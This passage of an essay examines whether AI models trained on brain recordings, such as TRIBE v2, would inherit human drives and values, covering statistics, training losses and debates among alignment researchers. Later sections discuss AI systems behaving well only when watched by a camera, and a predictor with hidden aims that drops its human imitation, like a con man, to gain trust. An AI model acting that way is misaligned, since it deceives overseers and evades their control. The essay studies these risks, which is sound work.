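Here σ is the size of the noise, n is the number of independent samples, and sd(h) is the standard deviation of hunger, which measures how widely hunger varies in the data. When sd(h) is much smaller in a sample than in ordinary life, statisticians call the problem range restriction.

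Suppose the true slope is 0.2 and the noise is 10. In a study that includes both starving and well-fed people, sd(h) might be 20. With 100 samples, the standard error is 10 / (10 × 20) = 0.05, so the true effect is four times the uncertainty and researchers would probably detect it. If all the volunteers have eaten recently, sd(h) might be only 2. The standard error is then 0.5, more than twice the effect itself. Because the spread is a tenth as large, the researchers would need 100 times as many samples, or 10,000, to get the standard error back to 0.05.

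Real studies are likely to do worse than the formula suggests. It assumes the researchers have measured h, whereas the model would have to infer it. It also assumes independent samples, but a person's hunger hardly changes from one second to the next. The main training data for TRIBE v2 contain about 1.6 million seconds of fMRI, so the number of distinct levels of hunger is far smaller than that, and closer to the number of visits to the scanner. Volunteers in these studies have agreed to lie still and watch a film. They may be bored, slightly hungry or a little nervous, but few will be starving, enraged or exhausted.

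Meta's data preparation makes the problem worse. d'Ascoli and colleagues standardised the signal at each point in the brain within each recording session, giving every session the same average and spread. The sessions averaged about ten minutes. If hunger raised activity in some region throughout a session, this step removed the increase. The team then removed slow drifts, with good reason, because the model could otherwise use them to get a higher score without predicting brain responses any better. But drives can also change over minutes or hours, as when a person gradually loses patience, and the procedure does not distinguish these changes from scanner drift.

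A drive could still affect the recordings. Hunger, for instance, could strengthen the response to scenes with food relative to scenes without it. Films also arouse some social feelings. If people resemble the mice that watched others fight, viewers of a violent film may enter a milder version of the state that accompanies real violence. The recordings therefore probably contain more information about pity and fear, which films can arouse, than about severe hunger or the temptations of power.

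An autoregressive model trained on brain activity might estimate a drive's current level well but have no reliable rule for what raises or lowers it. For example, it might learn that a certain pattern of activity means hunger and predict a stronger response to bread. But to learn that eating reduces hunger, it would need recordings of people eating.

### Absent and frozen drives

A model that fails to learn how a drive varies can still reproduce the drive's effect at one level. Let s be the strength of the smell of bread, and suppose that a person's response is:

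y = cs + dsh

If c = 1, d = 0.1 and every volunteer has a hunger level of 2, the response is always 1.2s, and the model will learn to multiply s by 1.2. Its predictions will be right for these volunteers. At a hunger level of 10, a real person's response would be 2s, but the model would still predict 1.2s, because it has in effect fixed hunger at 2. If hunger were absent altogether, the model would predict s, which would be slightly wrong even for the volunteers.

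A model trained on brain recordings is more likely to have drives fixed in one state than no drives at all, because the volunteers had working hypothalami and their drives influenced everything the scanner measured. The model will have learned the reactions of someone who is calm, fed and among friendly staff, so it may seem convincingly human in similar situations. Only tests designed to change the model's needs would show whether its drives change as a person's would.

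Frozen drives could prevent some misconduct, since a bookkeeper who never became hungry, tired or angry would have fewer occasions to cheat. But motives are useful partly because they change with the situation. If the concern of the woman who found a wallet were frozen, she would hurry no more to return it if it held a prescription than if it held a library card, and she might keep searching for the owner after he had come back.

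The regions that recordings cover poorly are involved in rage, dominance and sexual competition, so leaving them out could make a model less dangerous. But the same regions are also involved in seeking company and, according to Byrnes's theory, supply the signals behind shame, empathy and the wish for others' approval. Recording methods miss tissue that is deep, small or risky to reach, whether or not the drive it supports is good.

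Engineers also could not easily remove the bad drives and keep the good ones. Nair and colleagues mention neurons in the female hypothalamus that a mother mouse needs in order to attack male or female intruders near her young. These neurons can make a virgin female attack too. In a mother, this aggression is part of protecting her pups. A model that lacked both aggression and care would be unlikely to attack anyone out of anger, but it would also have no motive of its own to protect anyone. Its actions as an agent would depend heavily on the goals its developers gave it.

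### Recording drives or adding them by hand

The easiest remedy is to vary the volunteers' needs. Researchers could scan the same people hungry and fed, rested and tired, and after a day alone and a day with friends. By the formula above, increasing the spread in a drive tenfold helps as much as collecting 100 times the data. They could also measure hormones, heart rate and pupil size, give these to the model as inputs, and preserve differences between sessions when they prepare the data. These steps would help with ordinary needs but much less with extreme states, because no ethics board would let researchers starve volunteers or drive them to violence.

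Recording the drive systems directly is harder. High-field scanners like the one in Stanford's planned project should image small, deep structures more clearly. Researchers have much better access to these structures in animals, as the mouse experiments show. But a model trained on mouse recordings would learn the drives of mice, and a mouse's hypothalamus cannot show how people come to feel guilt.

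Engineers could instead write the drives by hand, giving the system a few internal variables, rules for what raises and lowers them, and rewards that depend on their levels. This is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. He expects future AI systems, like the brain, to have both a learning part and a steering part, and wants to know which innate signals lead people to care about each other. The essay in Asterisk suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. The essayist thinks testing such ideas would require very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

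How feasible this is depends on whether the drives can be separated from the rest of the brain. *Neuroscience and Alignment*, an online essay, expresses the hope that the brain contains clean "generators of values" that researchers could understand without understanding everything else. If it doesn't, the essay argues, human morality may depend on the whole brain, so that only an emulation would have it. A commenter replies that a person's moral reasoning has settled into a balance with social pressures and biological limits, and might change if it were moved into a brain hundreds of times larger.

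The commenter's worry has some force for a model trained on recordings. A hand-written drive for compassion has to respond to other people's suffering, so engineers would have to find where the network represents suffering and connect the drive to it. An alien predictor might not represent suffering in any one place, or might represent only the brain responses that usually accompany it. In Byrnes's theory, people form these connections gradually as they develop, with the drives present throughout. Adding the drives after training would skip that process, and the system would have to make up for it through later learning.

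Writing the drives by hand would also mean that engineers decide what the system finds rewarding. Its motives would then come partly from them, and the donor's good character would no longer be a reason to trust those motives. The recordings might still supply human concepts for the drives to act on. But the engineers would have to specify compassion well enough for a machine to learn from it, which is much the same problem that copying a person was supposed to avoid.

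## What the training objective rewards

Recordings shape a model only through its training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise or maximise. Even complete recordings of the brain's drive systems would therefore pass on a motive only if capturing it improved the model's predictions.

### Two objectives

An encoding model such as TRIBE v2 usually minimises the mean squared error:

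L = average over t of [m(t) − f(i(t), i(t−1), …)]²

The training loss L is lowest when the network predicts the average response to each stimulus. Suppose a volunteer watches a clip of a bakery many times, hungry half the time and full the other half. A patch of her cortex responds with a strength of 2 when she is hungry and 1.2 when she is full. The best prediction is 1.6, which is off by 0.4 every time, giving a squared error of 0.16. No network that receives only the clip can achieve a lower average error, however large it is.

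An autoregressive model can use squared error too, but it typically assigns a probability to each thing that might happen next, and training maximises the log-probability of what did happen:

maximise the average over t of log p(m(t+1) | m(t), m(t−1), …, i(t), i(t−1), …)

The vertical bar means "given". The loss is the negative of this quantity, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.01 nats if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.99, and 0.69 nats if it gave a probability of 0.5.

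Minnick, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeProphecy*, use this objective to compare networks on recordings from mice. Each network receives half a second of spike counts, divided into bins of 50 milliseconds, from up to 1,998 neurons. It predicts the counts in the next bin, without any information about what the mouse saw or did. If the network expects a neuron to fire λ times and it fires x times, the loss is:

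λ − x log λ + log(x!)

For a neuron that fires in about one bin in 50, a correct λ of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.02 nats when the neuron is silent and 3.9 nats when it fires once. The average loss is about 0.1 nats per bin, so the total for a thousand such neurons would be about 100 nats per bin.

### What a score means

On its cleanest test data, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. The predictions accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in that response (the square of the correlation).

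Some of the rest may be noise that no model could predict. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the score that a perfect model would get. They present the same stimulus several times and check how much of the response recurs, because, as *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains, an encoding model can explain only the reproducible part. If they average the responses to n presentations, the ceiling on the correlation is:

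√(S / (S + N/n))

S is the variance of the reproducible signal and N is the variance of the noise. If N is three times S, the correlation ceiling is 0.5 for a single presentation and 0.88 for the average of ten, the number of repeats in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023). A correlation of 0.4 would be 80% of the ceiling for a single presentation but less than half of the ceiling for the average of ten.

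D'Ascoli and colleagues do not report a noise ceiling for TRIBE v2, but *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) estimates one for the earlier model, using two films that each volunteer watched twice. That model's correlation averaged 54 per cent of the ceiling, which means it captured about 29 per cent of the explainable variance, because variance depends on the square of the correlation. The paper mistakenly gives the share of variance as 54 per cent. The ceiling may also be too low. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual methods underestimate it in various settings, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are.

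The definition of noise matters even more for motivation. Maier and colleagues include in it ongoing brain activity that the stimulus does not drive. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* lists attention, breathing and measurement error among the factors models usually leave out. If a volunteer is hungry at one viewing and worried about money at the next, the resulting differences in her brain activity count as noise. An encoding model could reach the noise ceiling without capturing any of them. An autoregressive model might exceed it, because it predicts from earlier brain activity, which could reveal that she is hungry.

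*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) independently tested TRIBE v2 on the bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts from an earlier brain-imaging study. The model predicted the direction of 11 of the 14 reported effects, where guessing would get about seven. Its correct predictions were mostly in brain regions that process vision. Such predictions could help someone plan an experiment on charts, but the result is very weak evidence about anything as remote from vision as a person's motives.

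### Carrying a state forward

An encoding model has nothing that could count as a motivation of its own. It might represent a viewer's motives in some detail, including suspense that builds over the 100 seconds of film that TRIBE v2 takes in at a time. But a viewer who wants to know how a thriller ends can stay up to watch it, and she stops caring once she finds out. The model selects no actions, its output doesn't affect which scene it receives next, and it retains nothing of the suspense once the clip has left its input.

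An autoregressive model can keep such a trace. In many designs, the network updates an internal state, h, at each step and bases its next prediction on it:

h(t+1) = u(h(t), m(t), i(t))

When the model runs on its own output, its predicted activity replaces m(t). A state that resembles hunger could then outlast the sight of bread and change how the model responds to later inputs. Motivation requires a lasting state like this, but such a state isn't enough, since a weather forecast also carries a storm forward from hour to hour and nobody thinks the forecast has motivations.

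How long a network can track a state depends on its design. The networks in *SpikeProphecy* use only the previous half second of activity, whereas the aggressive state that Nair and colleagues found in mice took more than 50 seconds to fade. A network with such a short window could detect that state only if it still showed in the recorded neurons' latest activity. Minnick and colleagues suggest that the window is too short for the hippocampus, which was among the hardest regions to predict. A longer window would help, but training would still favour tracking a slow state only as far as this improved predictions of the next 50 milliseconds.

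### The cost of misjudging a temptation

Suppose researchers record 1,000 neurons in a bookkeeper's brain and train an autoregressive model on them. In one bin in 10,000, she notices that she could take money without anyone finding out. She refrains with probability 0.99, but the model gives this a probability of only 0.5. The average extra loss in that bin is:

0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

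Averaged over all 10,000 bins, this is 0.000064 nats per bin, out of a total of perhaps 100. The table shows how much other errors add to the loss, and how often a system that acted on the model's probabilities would resist ten separate temptations.

| Probability of refraining | Extra loss in the temptation bin (nats) | Extra loss per bin, on average (nats) | Chance of refraining ten times out of ten |
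|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.000007 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.000064 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.00045 | practically nil |

Reducing the loss on a single neuron by 0.1 per cent would save 0.0001 nats per bin, more than the model would gain by correcting the error in the third row. A model that made an honest woman almost certain to steal would score nearly the same as a correct one.

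Misjudging the bookkeeper's choice adds about 0.64 nats to the training loss per temptation, however many neurons the choice affects and however long its consequences last. This is because during training, the model predicts each bin from the activity that researchers actually recorded. Once her choice shows in that activity, the model can use it to predict the consequences correctly. The effects of the error build up only when the model runs on its own output.

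Misjudging the bookkeeper still adds slightly to the loss, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible score would require the correct probability. The example also assumes many temptations, probably more than real recordings would contain. With bins of 50 milliseconds, she faces one about every eight minutes, or 720 in 100 hours of recording. A large network might well learn from so many cases, especially if they had features in common. It might also work out her response from ordinary decisions that involve the same circuits. The model would therefore not necessarily misjudge her, but a good overall score is almost no evidence that it has judged her correctly. If the recordings contain no temptations, misjudging how she would respond to one does not increase the training loss at all.

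On real benchmarks, a method can have a low average error and still predict poorly. In *SpikeProphecy*, repeating the spike count from the previous time bin gave a smaller average absolute error (0.260) than the best neural network (0.283), because most bins contain no spikes. Yet the correlation between these repeated counts and the real ones was about zero, compared with 0.5 for the network. Averages also depend on what the test contains. The first TRIBE scored 0.32 on an unseen season of *Friends*, a series it had trained on, but 0.21 on a set of unfamiliar films and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. A situation that tests trustworthiness, such as an opportunity to steal, differs from an episode of *Friends* even more than the Chaplin film does.

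Researchers could give temptations more weight in training. If they multiplied the loss on temptations by 10,000, the error in the example would add an average of 0.64 nats per bin, and training would be much less likely to leave it uncorrected. But they would first have to record and label enough temptations. They would have to decide which moments test a person's character, and they could easily overlook a kind of temptation that only a powerful AI system would face.

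### Pooling many donors

Developers have good reason to combine recordings from many people, since each person can supply only a limited amount of data. The first TRIBE scored 0.31 when one network learned from all four volunteers, and 0.29 when each volunteer had a separate network. Cosmic Echo's blog post *Possibilities for low-fidelity mind uploading* imagines training an autoregressive model on EEG from 10,000 people over 500 days and calls the result "a general mind-uploader".

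Pooling donors' data helps a model learn what they have in common, but it can average out differences in their values. Suppose a film shows a man keeping a foreigner's wallet. In 60 per cent of donors, some measure of disapproval rises by 1, and in the other 40 per cent it falls by 1. If an encoding model has no input identifying the donor, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a mild disapproval that none of the donors feels.

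TRIBE v2 can avoid this because it has a separate last layer for each participant. However, d'Ascoli and colleagues also train a shared layer to predict the response of a group, and they use it for simulated experiments. During training, this layer replaces the individual layers with a probability of 10 per cent. Adapting the model to a new person with at most an hour of their recordings improves its predictions. But people's brains differ in anatomy as well as in character, so a model that predicts someone's brain activity better does not necessarily capture their values better.

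An autoregressive model that outputs probabilities can mix up different people, even though it does not have to average their opposing responses into a compromise. Suppose 90 per cent of donors are honest and refuse a bribe with probability 0.99, while the rest are corrupt and refuse with probability 0.1. The correct probability for a donor chosen at random is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.9. About 81 per cent of the real donors would refuse ten bribes in a row. A model that drew each answer independently with the 0.9 probability would do so only 35 per cent of the time, because it would behave like an honest person on one occasion and a corrupt one on the next. A label for each donor would solve this, and a long memory might too. After one refusal, the probability that the donor is honest rises from 90 to about 99 per cent, but a model can use this only if it still has access to that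 refusal when the next bribe is offered.

Scoring methods can also hide such differences. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that researchers often treat variation between participants as part of the noise ceiling. A disagreement about right and wrong would then count as variation the model isn't expected to predict.

*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes training a neural network on data from many people, labelled by person, and then specialising it to one individual by scanning as little of their brain as possible. It assumes that human brains have a great deal in common and that personal identity depends especially on certain regions, such as the prefrontal cortex. If both assumptions hold, the method would save a lot of scanning, but a person's distinctive values would make up only a small part of what the network has to predict. Training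 could easily neglect them, much as it could neglect a rare temptation.

Some blurring might improve safety by diluting the cruelty of an unusually cruel donor. It would also dilute unusual courage, and it wouldn't reduce faults that most donors share, such as favouring their own group.

### Whether brain data narrow the possibilities

In the arithmetic so far, a temptation is a separate item in the loss, but a network cannot adjust each prediction separately, because the same parameters contribute to many of them. Matching a donor's brain activity in ordinary situations might therefore affect what the network does in rare ones. This gives some support to Mineault and colleagues' suggestion that brain data might rule out many unsafe systems, because it constrains a model more than behaviour alone does.

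For example, two systems might both hand in every wallet they find, one because it responds to the owner's distress and the other because it responds to a security camera. Their behaviour would look the same unless someone turned off the camera. Brain recordings might reveal the difference, because a model trained on them would also have to predict how the donor's brain responds to the owner and to the camera.

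Adding data can only reduce the number of networks that fit, but safety depends on which ones are left. Suppose 1,000 networks reproduce a donor's behaviour, 100 of them are safe, and brain data rule out 900. If 50 of the remaining 100 are safe, the proportion of safe networks has risen from 10 to 50 per cent. If the data rule out safe and unsafe networks at the same rate, only 10 safe ones remain and the proportion is still 10 per cent. The roadmap's argument therefore depends on brain data ruling out a larger share of the unsafe networks than of the safe ones. The temptation example is a reason to doubt that they would, because a network can misjudge a temptation and still fit the recordings almost perfectly.

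A dataset can also constrain a model less than its size suggests. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at thousands of points on the cortex, but activity at nearby points tends to rise and fall together. Mineault and colleagues estimated how many independent patterns of neural activity researchers can reliably measure in several animals. They found about 30 in *C. elegans*, a tenth of its number of neurons, and hundreds in larval zebrafish, less than 0.1 per cent of their number of neurons. They point out that these figures depend partly on how varied the animals' behaviour and surroundings were. Recordings of people making real choices in a scanner would probably constrain a model more usefully than further recordings of people watching a sitcom.

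Some experiments support the general idea. Mineault and colleagues cite studies in which more varied data, or the requirement to match a connectome, helped models cope with new conditions. But such models are not necessarily safe, since they could reproduce a donor's greed as reliably as her honesty. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that their premise "will need careful examination". The argument would be much stronger if networks that predict brain activity well also tended to work as the brain does. Such a network might respond to a temptation as the donor would, even if the recordings included no similar temptation.

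## Does predicting a brain require copying it?

A network that accurately predicts brain activity might work as the brain does, in which case it might also inherit the motives of the person whose brain was recorded. It could also reach the same predictions through a process very unlike the brain's. Most arguments on either side come from debates about language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Some of these arguments change considerably when applied to networks that predict neural activity.

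### Whether prediction is harder than being the person

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who is very pessimistic about advanced AI, argues that predicting people is a different task from being a person, and a harder one. The internet probably contains lists of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever wrote such a list picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicting the list from left to right has to work out the primes from the product, which can be practically impossible. Similarly, a person making up nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a model predicting those words has to work out what that person would think of. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if language models came to think like people in order to predict them.

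Part of his argument carries over to brain recordings. Imagine that one of the bookkeeper's neurons has a 0.1 probability of firing in the next moment if she is rested and 0.5 if she is tired, and that the recorded activity leaves a 25 per cent chance that she is tired. The best prediction is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. Her brain never works out this figure. She is either tired or rested, and the neuron behaves accordingly. In general:

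p(m(t+1) | m(t), m(t−1), …) = Σ p(m(t+1) | s) × p(s | m(t), m(t−1), …)

The sum covers every state s that the donor's brain could be in. The first factor describes how activity develops from a given state, and the second is the probability of that state given the recordings. Her brain doesn't need the second factor, because it is already in one particular state. Thirty unrecorded neurons that each either fire or stay silent allow over a billion combinations, so a network may devote much of its capacity to inferring the state, which her brain never has to do.

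Better recordings would shrink this problem. If researchers recorded the complete state of the brain, one value of s would have a probability of 1, and the network would only have to learn how each state leads to the next. Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, argues that if a person were deterministic, predicting her actions would be no harder than simulating her, so training would be less likely to produce anything cleverer than a simulation. He suggests giving the network detailed recordings of her brain, which would make her next action easy to predict. The delay between the recordings and the action would grow as training went on, so that the network could not just read off a decision she had already made. Wyeth would train the network from scratch, because a large existing model might start out much more capable than she is.

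In his view, the biggest obstacle is that the network may also have to predict the world around the person whose brain it predicts. The networks in *SpikeProphecy* have this problem because they receive no information about what the mouse sees. If someone switches on a light, the mouse's brain responds, but the network would have had to predict the light to predict that response. Giving the model the stimulus as an input largely solves this. A person watching a known film in a scanner is then easier to predict than internet text, which is full of election results and scientific findings that nobody could have deduced from the preceding words.

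Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, agrees with Yudkowsky that language models are predictors, and expects that in the limit they would think very differently from people and be much more intelligent. But he doubts that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about real models. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which one player sees an encrypted copy of the other's move in advance. That player would have to break the encryption to play perfectly, but could win a third of the games without doing anything impressive.

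His reply is even stronger for brain models, which are far from perfect predictors. The first TRIBE model captured less than a third of the explainable variance, which a network can do without superhuman inference and without copying a brain. The claim that perfect prediction would require a copy is, like Yudkowsky's, about a limit that current models are far from reaching.

### An actress and a lookup table

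Yudkowsky also compares the predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She can make the same mistakes on stage without being as error-prone as he is. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist points out that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make anyone drunk. The optimist asks why the same reasoning doesn't show that a network can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. The pessimist answers that arithmetic is only knowledge, whereas being nice is different from knowing how nice people behave.

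The philosopher Ned Block draws a similar distinction between pain and intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Philosophers have long imagined perfect actors who feel no pain but behave exactly as if they did, because they have an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain. Intelligence seems harder to fake, because any system that could pretend so well would apparently have to be intelligent. Kindness is more like pain, since an unkind man who badly wants to seem kind will behave kindly for as long as that desire lasts. So if a model predicts an honest bookkeeper well, this is better evidence that it has her knowledge of accounts than that it has her honesty.

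Block argues that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. He imagines a machine that stores every possible typed conversation of a set length, such as an hour, in which one party's replies are all sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and gives the next reply from it. It could pass for a person, but Block thinks it has no intelligence, because intelligence depends on how a system processes information. He does not require that processing to be human. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just as we do but had different psychological mechanisms.

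*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Whether or not that is right, motivation requires the right kind of internal state, which the machine lacks even if its list contains every reply a motivated person would give.

A similar table for brain activity would list what follows every possible history. With 1,000 neurons that each either fire or stay silent, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns in one time bin and about 10³⁰¹⁰ in a sequence of ten bins. Nobody could build such a table or collect the data to fill it. Block's machine shows that prediction does not logically require the brain's mechanism, but it is a poor model of anything training could produce, because a trained network has to find regularities that cover many cases with a limited number of parameters.

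These regularities may differ from the brain's own, as a simpler case in the dialogue illustrates. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network placed the numbers on a circle and used trigonometry to count around it. Another, with a slightly different design, found the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2 plus 4 and 8 plus 10 both make 6, and both midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Either method can give the right answer to sums outside the training data.

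The optimist in the dialogue finds this encouraging, because training data were enough to produce the right behaviour in new cases. The pessimist replies that messier tasks do not have a unique solution. For example, recordings of a bookkeeper's ordinary working day could fit several different responses to a bribe.

### What internal recordings add

*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, an online essay about emulations ("ems"), argues that recordings from inside the brain could supply information that behaviour doesn't reveal. It compares using brain implants to distilling a model using the teacher's internal activity. The essayist proposes recording kind volunteers and training a network whose modules follow the brain's layout. The essay argues that models that behaved like the volunteers would be aligned because they would be "basically copies", but concedes that a damaged copy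 might lack empathy or be insane. It says that EEG caps would probably provide too little data, and that implanting 100,000 fibres per person would probably be too much, given the medical risk.

In this proposal, part of the resemblance comes from the network's brain-like design. Without such a design, the brain's internal activity is just the output the network learns to produce. TRIBE v2, for example, estimates activity in a viewer's cortex, but it computes those estimates in its own layers, which need not resemble a cortex. A network that had to predict a person's brain activity as well as their behavior would need a better model of that person, but it could still work differently from the person's brain.

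An autoregressive model comes closer to copying, because each predicted pattern of activity can help to produce the next. Activity that corresponds to the bookkeeper's suspicion of a client can lead to activity that corresponds to her refusal, much as it does in her brain. If the model got all such steps right, only the computation within each step could differ from the brain's. This makes brain activity better training data than text, because a language model that runs on its own output receives only words. How much better depends on the recordings. Recording every neuron each millisecond would leave little room for a different mechanism between one state and the next, while one fMRI measurement per second leaves a great deal.

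However, a model can make accurate predictions without having the right causes. Suppose researchers record neurons A and B but not neuron C, and C makes A fire at once and B fire a moment later. The model will learn to predict B accurately from A. If C belongs to a circuit for guilt, A to one for fear of getting caught, and B to one for refusing a bribe, then the donor refuses because she would feel guilty, but the model represents someone who refuses out of fear. It would predict her brain activity well until she was offered a bribe she could take without risk.

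The dialogue describes a similar error in a network that learned to play a video game. During training, the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand edge, and the network kept heading right when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this. Researchers could likewise separate A's effects from C's by adding recordings made while they stimulate or silence particular neurons. They can do this much more easily in mice than in people.

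### Whether the simplest predictor resembles a brain

Wyeth argues that an AI system that serves a particular person across a huge range of tasks will need an increasingly sophisticated model of her that eventually amounts to an emulation. The model may leave out details such as how she bends her wrist when flossing, but it will probably have to reproduce whatever determines her preferences. He thinks a system that succeeded would very likely have done so in this way, though he does not claim that every attempt to build one would succeed.

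A commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes that brains and networks both have limited resources, and that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it. If the bookkeeper regularly reads a badly written 7 as a 1, a network that recognises digits as she does will make the same mistakes without having to learn each one separately. Her random slips follow no pattern, so a network with limited resources would gain little by trying to predict them. The commenter thinks these limits could lead a network towards human-like thinking or away from it.

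Training on brain activity probably pushes a model towards human-like solutions more than training on text does, because the model has to predict many regions at once and the same circuits contribute to many different tasks. Reproducing a shared circuit might be easier than learning each of its effects separately. But a mechanism that is simple in a brain can be complicated to reproduce in a network. For example, signals in the brain loop between regions, whereas a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before each prediction.

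In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes makes a related comparison between transformers and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones that fit the data. Given enough of another program's output, Solomonoff induction would find the program itself. A transformer can only find the closest match among the functions that transformers can compute. Whether the simplest accurate predictor of a brain is brain-like may therefore depend on how easily the network's design can express brain-like solutions.

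Some evidence suggests that a network's design matters less than one might expect. The dialogue cites word2vec and FastText, two programs that represent each word as a list of numbers. Their code and training texts differ, and their numbers look unrelated. But when each word is described by its similarity to a shared set of reference words, the two programs' descriptions look extremely similar. This is good evidence that separate networks can find the same structure in language, but much weaker evidence that they process words as a speaker's brain does. Two networks could also represent honesty in the same way without either being honest.

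### Imitation in people and in networks

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that language models imitate people by a process quite unlike anything in the human brain. When the next letter of a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. People have no mechanism that turns observation directly into action like this, because seeing someone act and sending commands to one's own muscles are different processes. A teenager who takes up skateboarding because her friend does it is acting on a wish to be like her friend. If someone she despised took it up, she might be less likely to try it. A language model imitates the text it is trained on without any such wish, regardless of who wrote it.

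Byrnes thinks language models can acquire human-like desires, habits and beliefs because these underlie the behaviour that the models reproduce. This is part of his explanation for why many language models seem fairly nice. He is much more worried about AI that learns from rewards and only observes people. If such a system sees a man queuing for ice cream, it learns what he wants and how he gets it, but it does not start to want ice cream or to care whether he gets any.

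Brain recordings would not make a system that only observes people care about them. A recording of a man's hypothalamus would provide more detail about his wish for ice cream, but the system could use this to please him or to manipulate him. For a system that imitates people, one advantage of recordings over text is that they can include desires that never lead to action. If a bookkeeper considers a bribe and silently turns it down, text may contain no trace of it, but a model of her brain activity might have to reproduce both the temptation and the restraint. However, predicted text becomes an action as soon as the model sends it to somebody, while a predicted pattern of cortical activity does nothing until engineers connect it to a body or a keyboard.

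Byrnes's point about learning is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to copy the whole mechanism. In his example, a transformer is trained to imitate a game-playing network as it improves over a million rounds of training on the Atari game Breakout. The game-playing network's parameters change throughout, but the transformer's are frozen once its training ends, and Byrnes thinks it could not practically reproduce all that learning in its temporary activity. He thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate how Joe changes over that month, or at least not in a way that would extend to years of work in an entirely new field.

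One commenter objects that a model could write notes to itself and consult them later. Byrnes replies that notes would help a model that lacked the basic concepts no more than a textbook would. Wyeth suggests a better answer: using imitation to train a system whose parameters keep changing, so that it learns to learn as people do. He and Byrnes disagree about whether this is practical.

The same limit applies to models of brain activity. The bookkeeper's brain includes the rule that lowers her expectations of the next pastry after a disappointing one. Recordings may show the effects of this rule, but a network with frozen parameters could follow it only while the disappointment remained in its input or internal state. Even a network that matched her very closely would therefore be a copy of her at only one stage of her life.

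### The predictor and the character

Janus, a pseudonymous writer, proposed in 2022 that language models are best understood as simulators. The laws of physics determine how events unfold, including the actions of people with goals, but the laws have no goals. A language model similarly continues a text using patterns it has learned. It can produce the words of George Washington or Darth Vader without being like either of them. On this view, the network that makes the predictions (the predictor) is separate from the person whose words it predicts (the character).

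A model trained on brain recordings simulates the donors whose brains were recorded. This has some advantages over training on text, which contains many fictional villains. If a donor watches *Star Wars* in a scanner, the model learns to predict the donor's reactions to Darth Vader, rather than Vader's thoughts. A model trained on many donors could still switch from simulating a kind person to simulating a less kind one if it lost track of whose brain it was predicting.

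If the character is kind and the predictor has no motives, the character's motives are the ones that matter, provided that nothing else selects the actions. Engineers might, for example, connect the predicted activity of the bookkeeper's motor cortex to a keyboard. If a lasting state in the model leads the system to refuse bribes, and that state changes with circumstances as her own concern for honesty would, then the system as a whole has that motivation. This holds even though the equations that update the state include no concern for honesty, since the chemistry of her neurons includes none either. The optimist in the dialogue takes much the same view, saying that we need not care whether the actress is "really drunk" as long as she stays in character.

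But a predictor without motives has no reason to keep the character kind, so the character's kindness is only as reliable as the predictions. If they gradually drift and the bookkeeper becomes careless or cruel, the model will go on predicting the new character just as readily. A real person who notices that she is becoming callous may be ashamed and try to change. The model will do this only if it predicts that the character would, and it has to get that prediction right while its others are going wrong.

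A predictor with aims of its own would be more dangerous, because it could stop imitating a human when that served those aims. The pessimist compares it to a con man who repays a $5 loan so that his victim will trust him with more. He argues that a model of a nice person inside an AI need not control the AI, just as an employee's beliefs about what the boss wants need not control the employee. The optimist replies that in a language model, the model of people is all there is, with no separate agent consulting it.

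Researchers disagree about how a predictor might acquire such aims. Wyeth accepts that training might produce a powerful planning process inside the network, because prediction can be harder than simulation, but he thinks it unclear whether that process would have any aim beyond predicting well. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that advanced imitators would threaten human survival, most of which involve a dangerous subroutine within the imitator. They conclude that such systems would probably not cause human extinction. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that an imitator would be as trustworthy as the person it imitates.

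Hidden aims are very unlikely in today's brain models. TRIBE v2, for example, is not rewarded for affecting the world, and planning would do little to improve its performance. The more likely problem with such models is that they lack motives and make poor predictions about people who have them.

### Shared preferences without a shared mechanism

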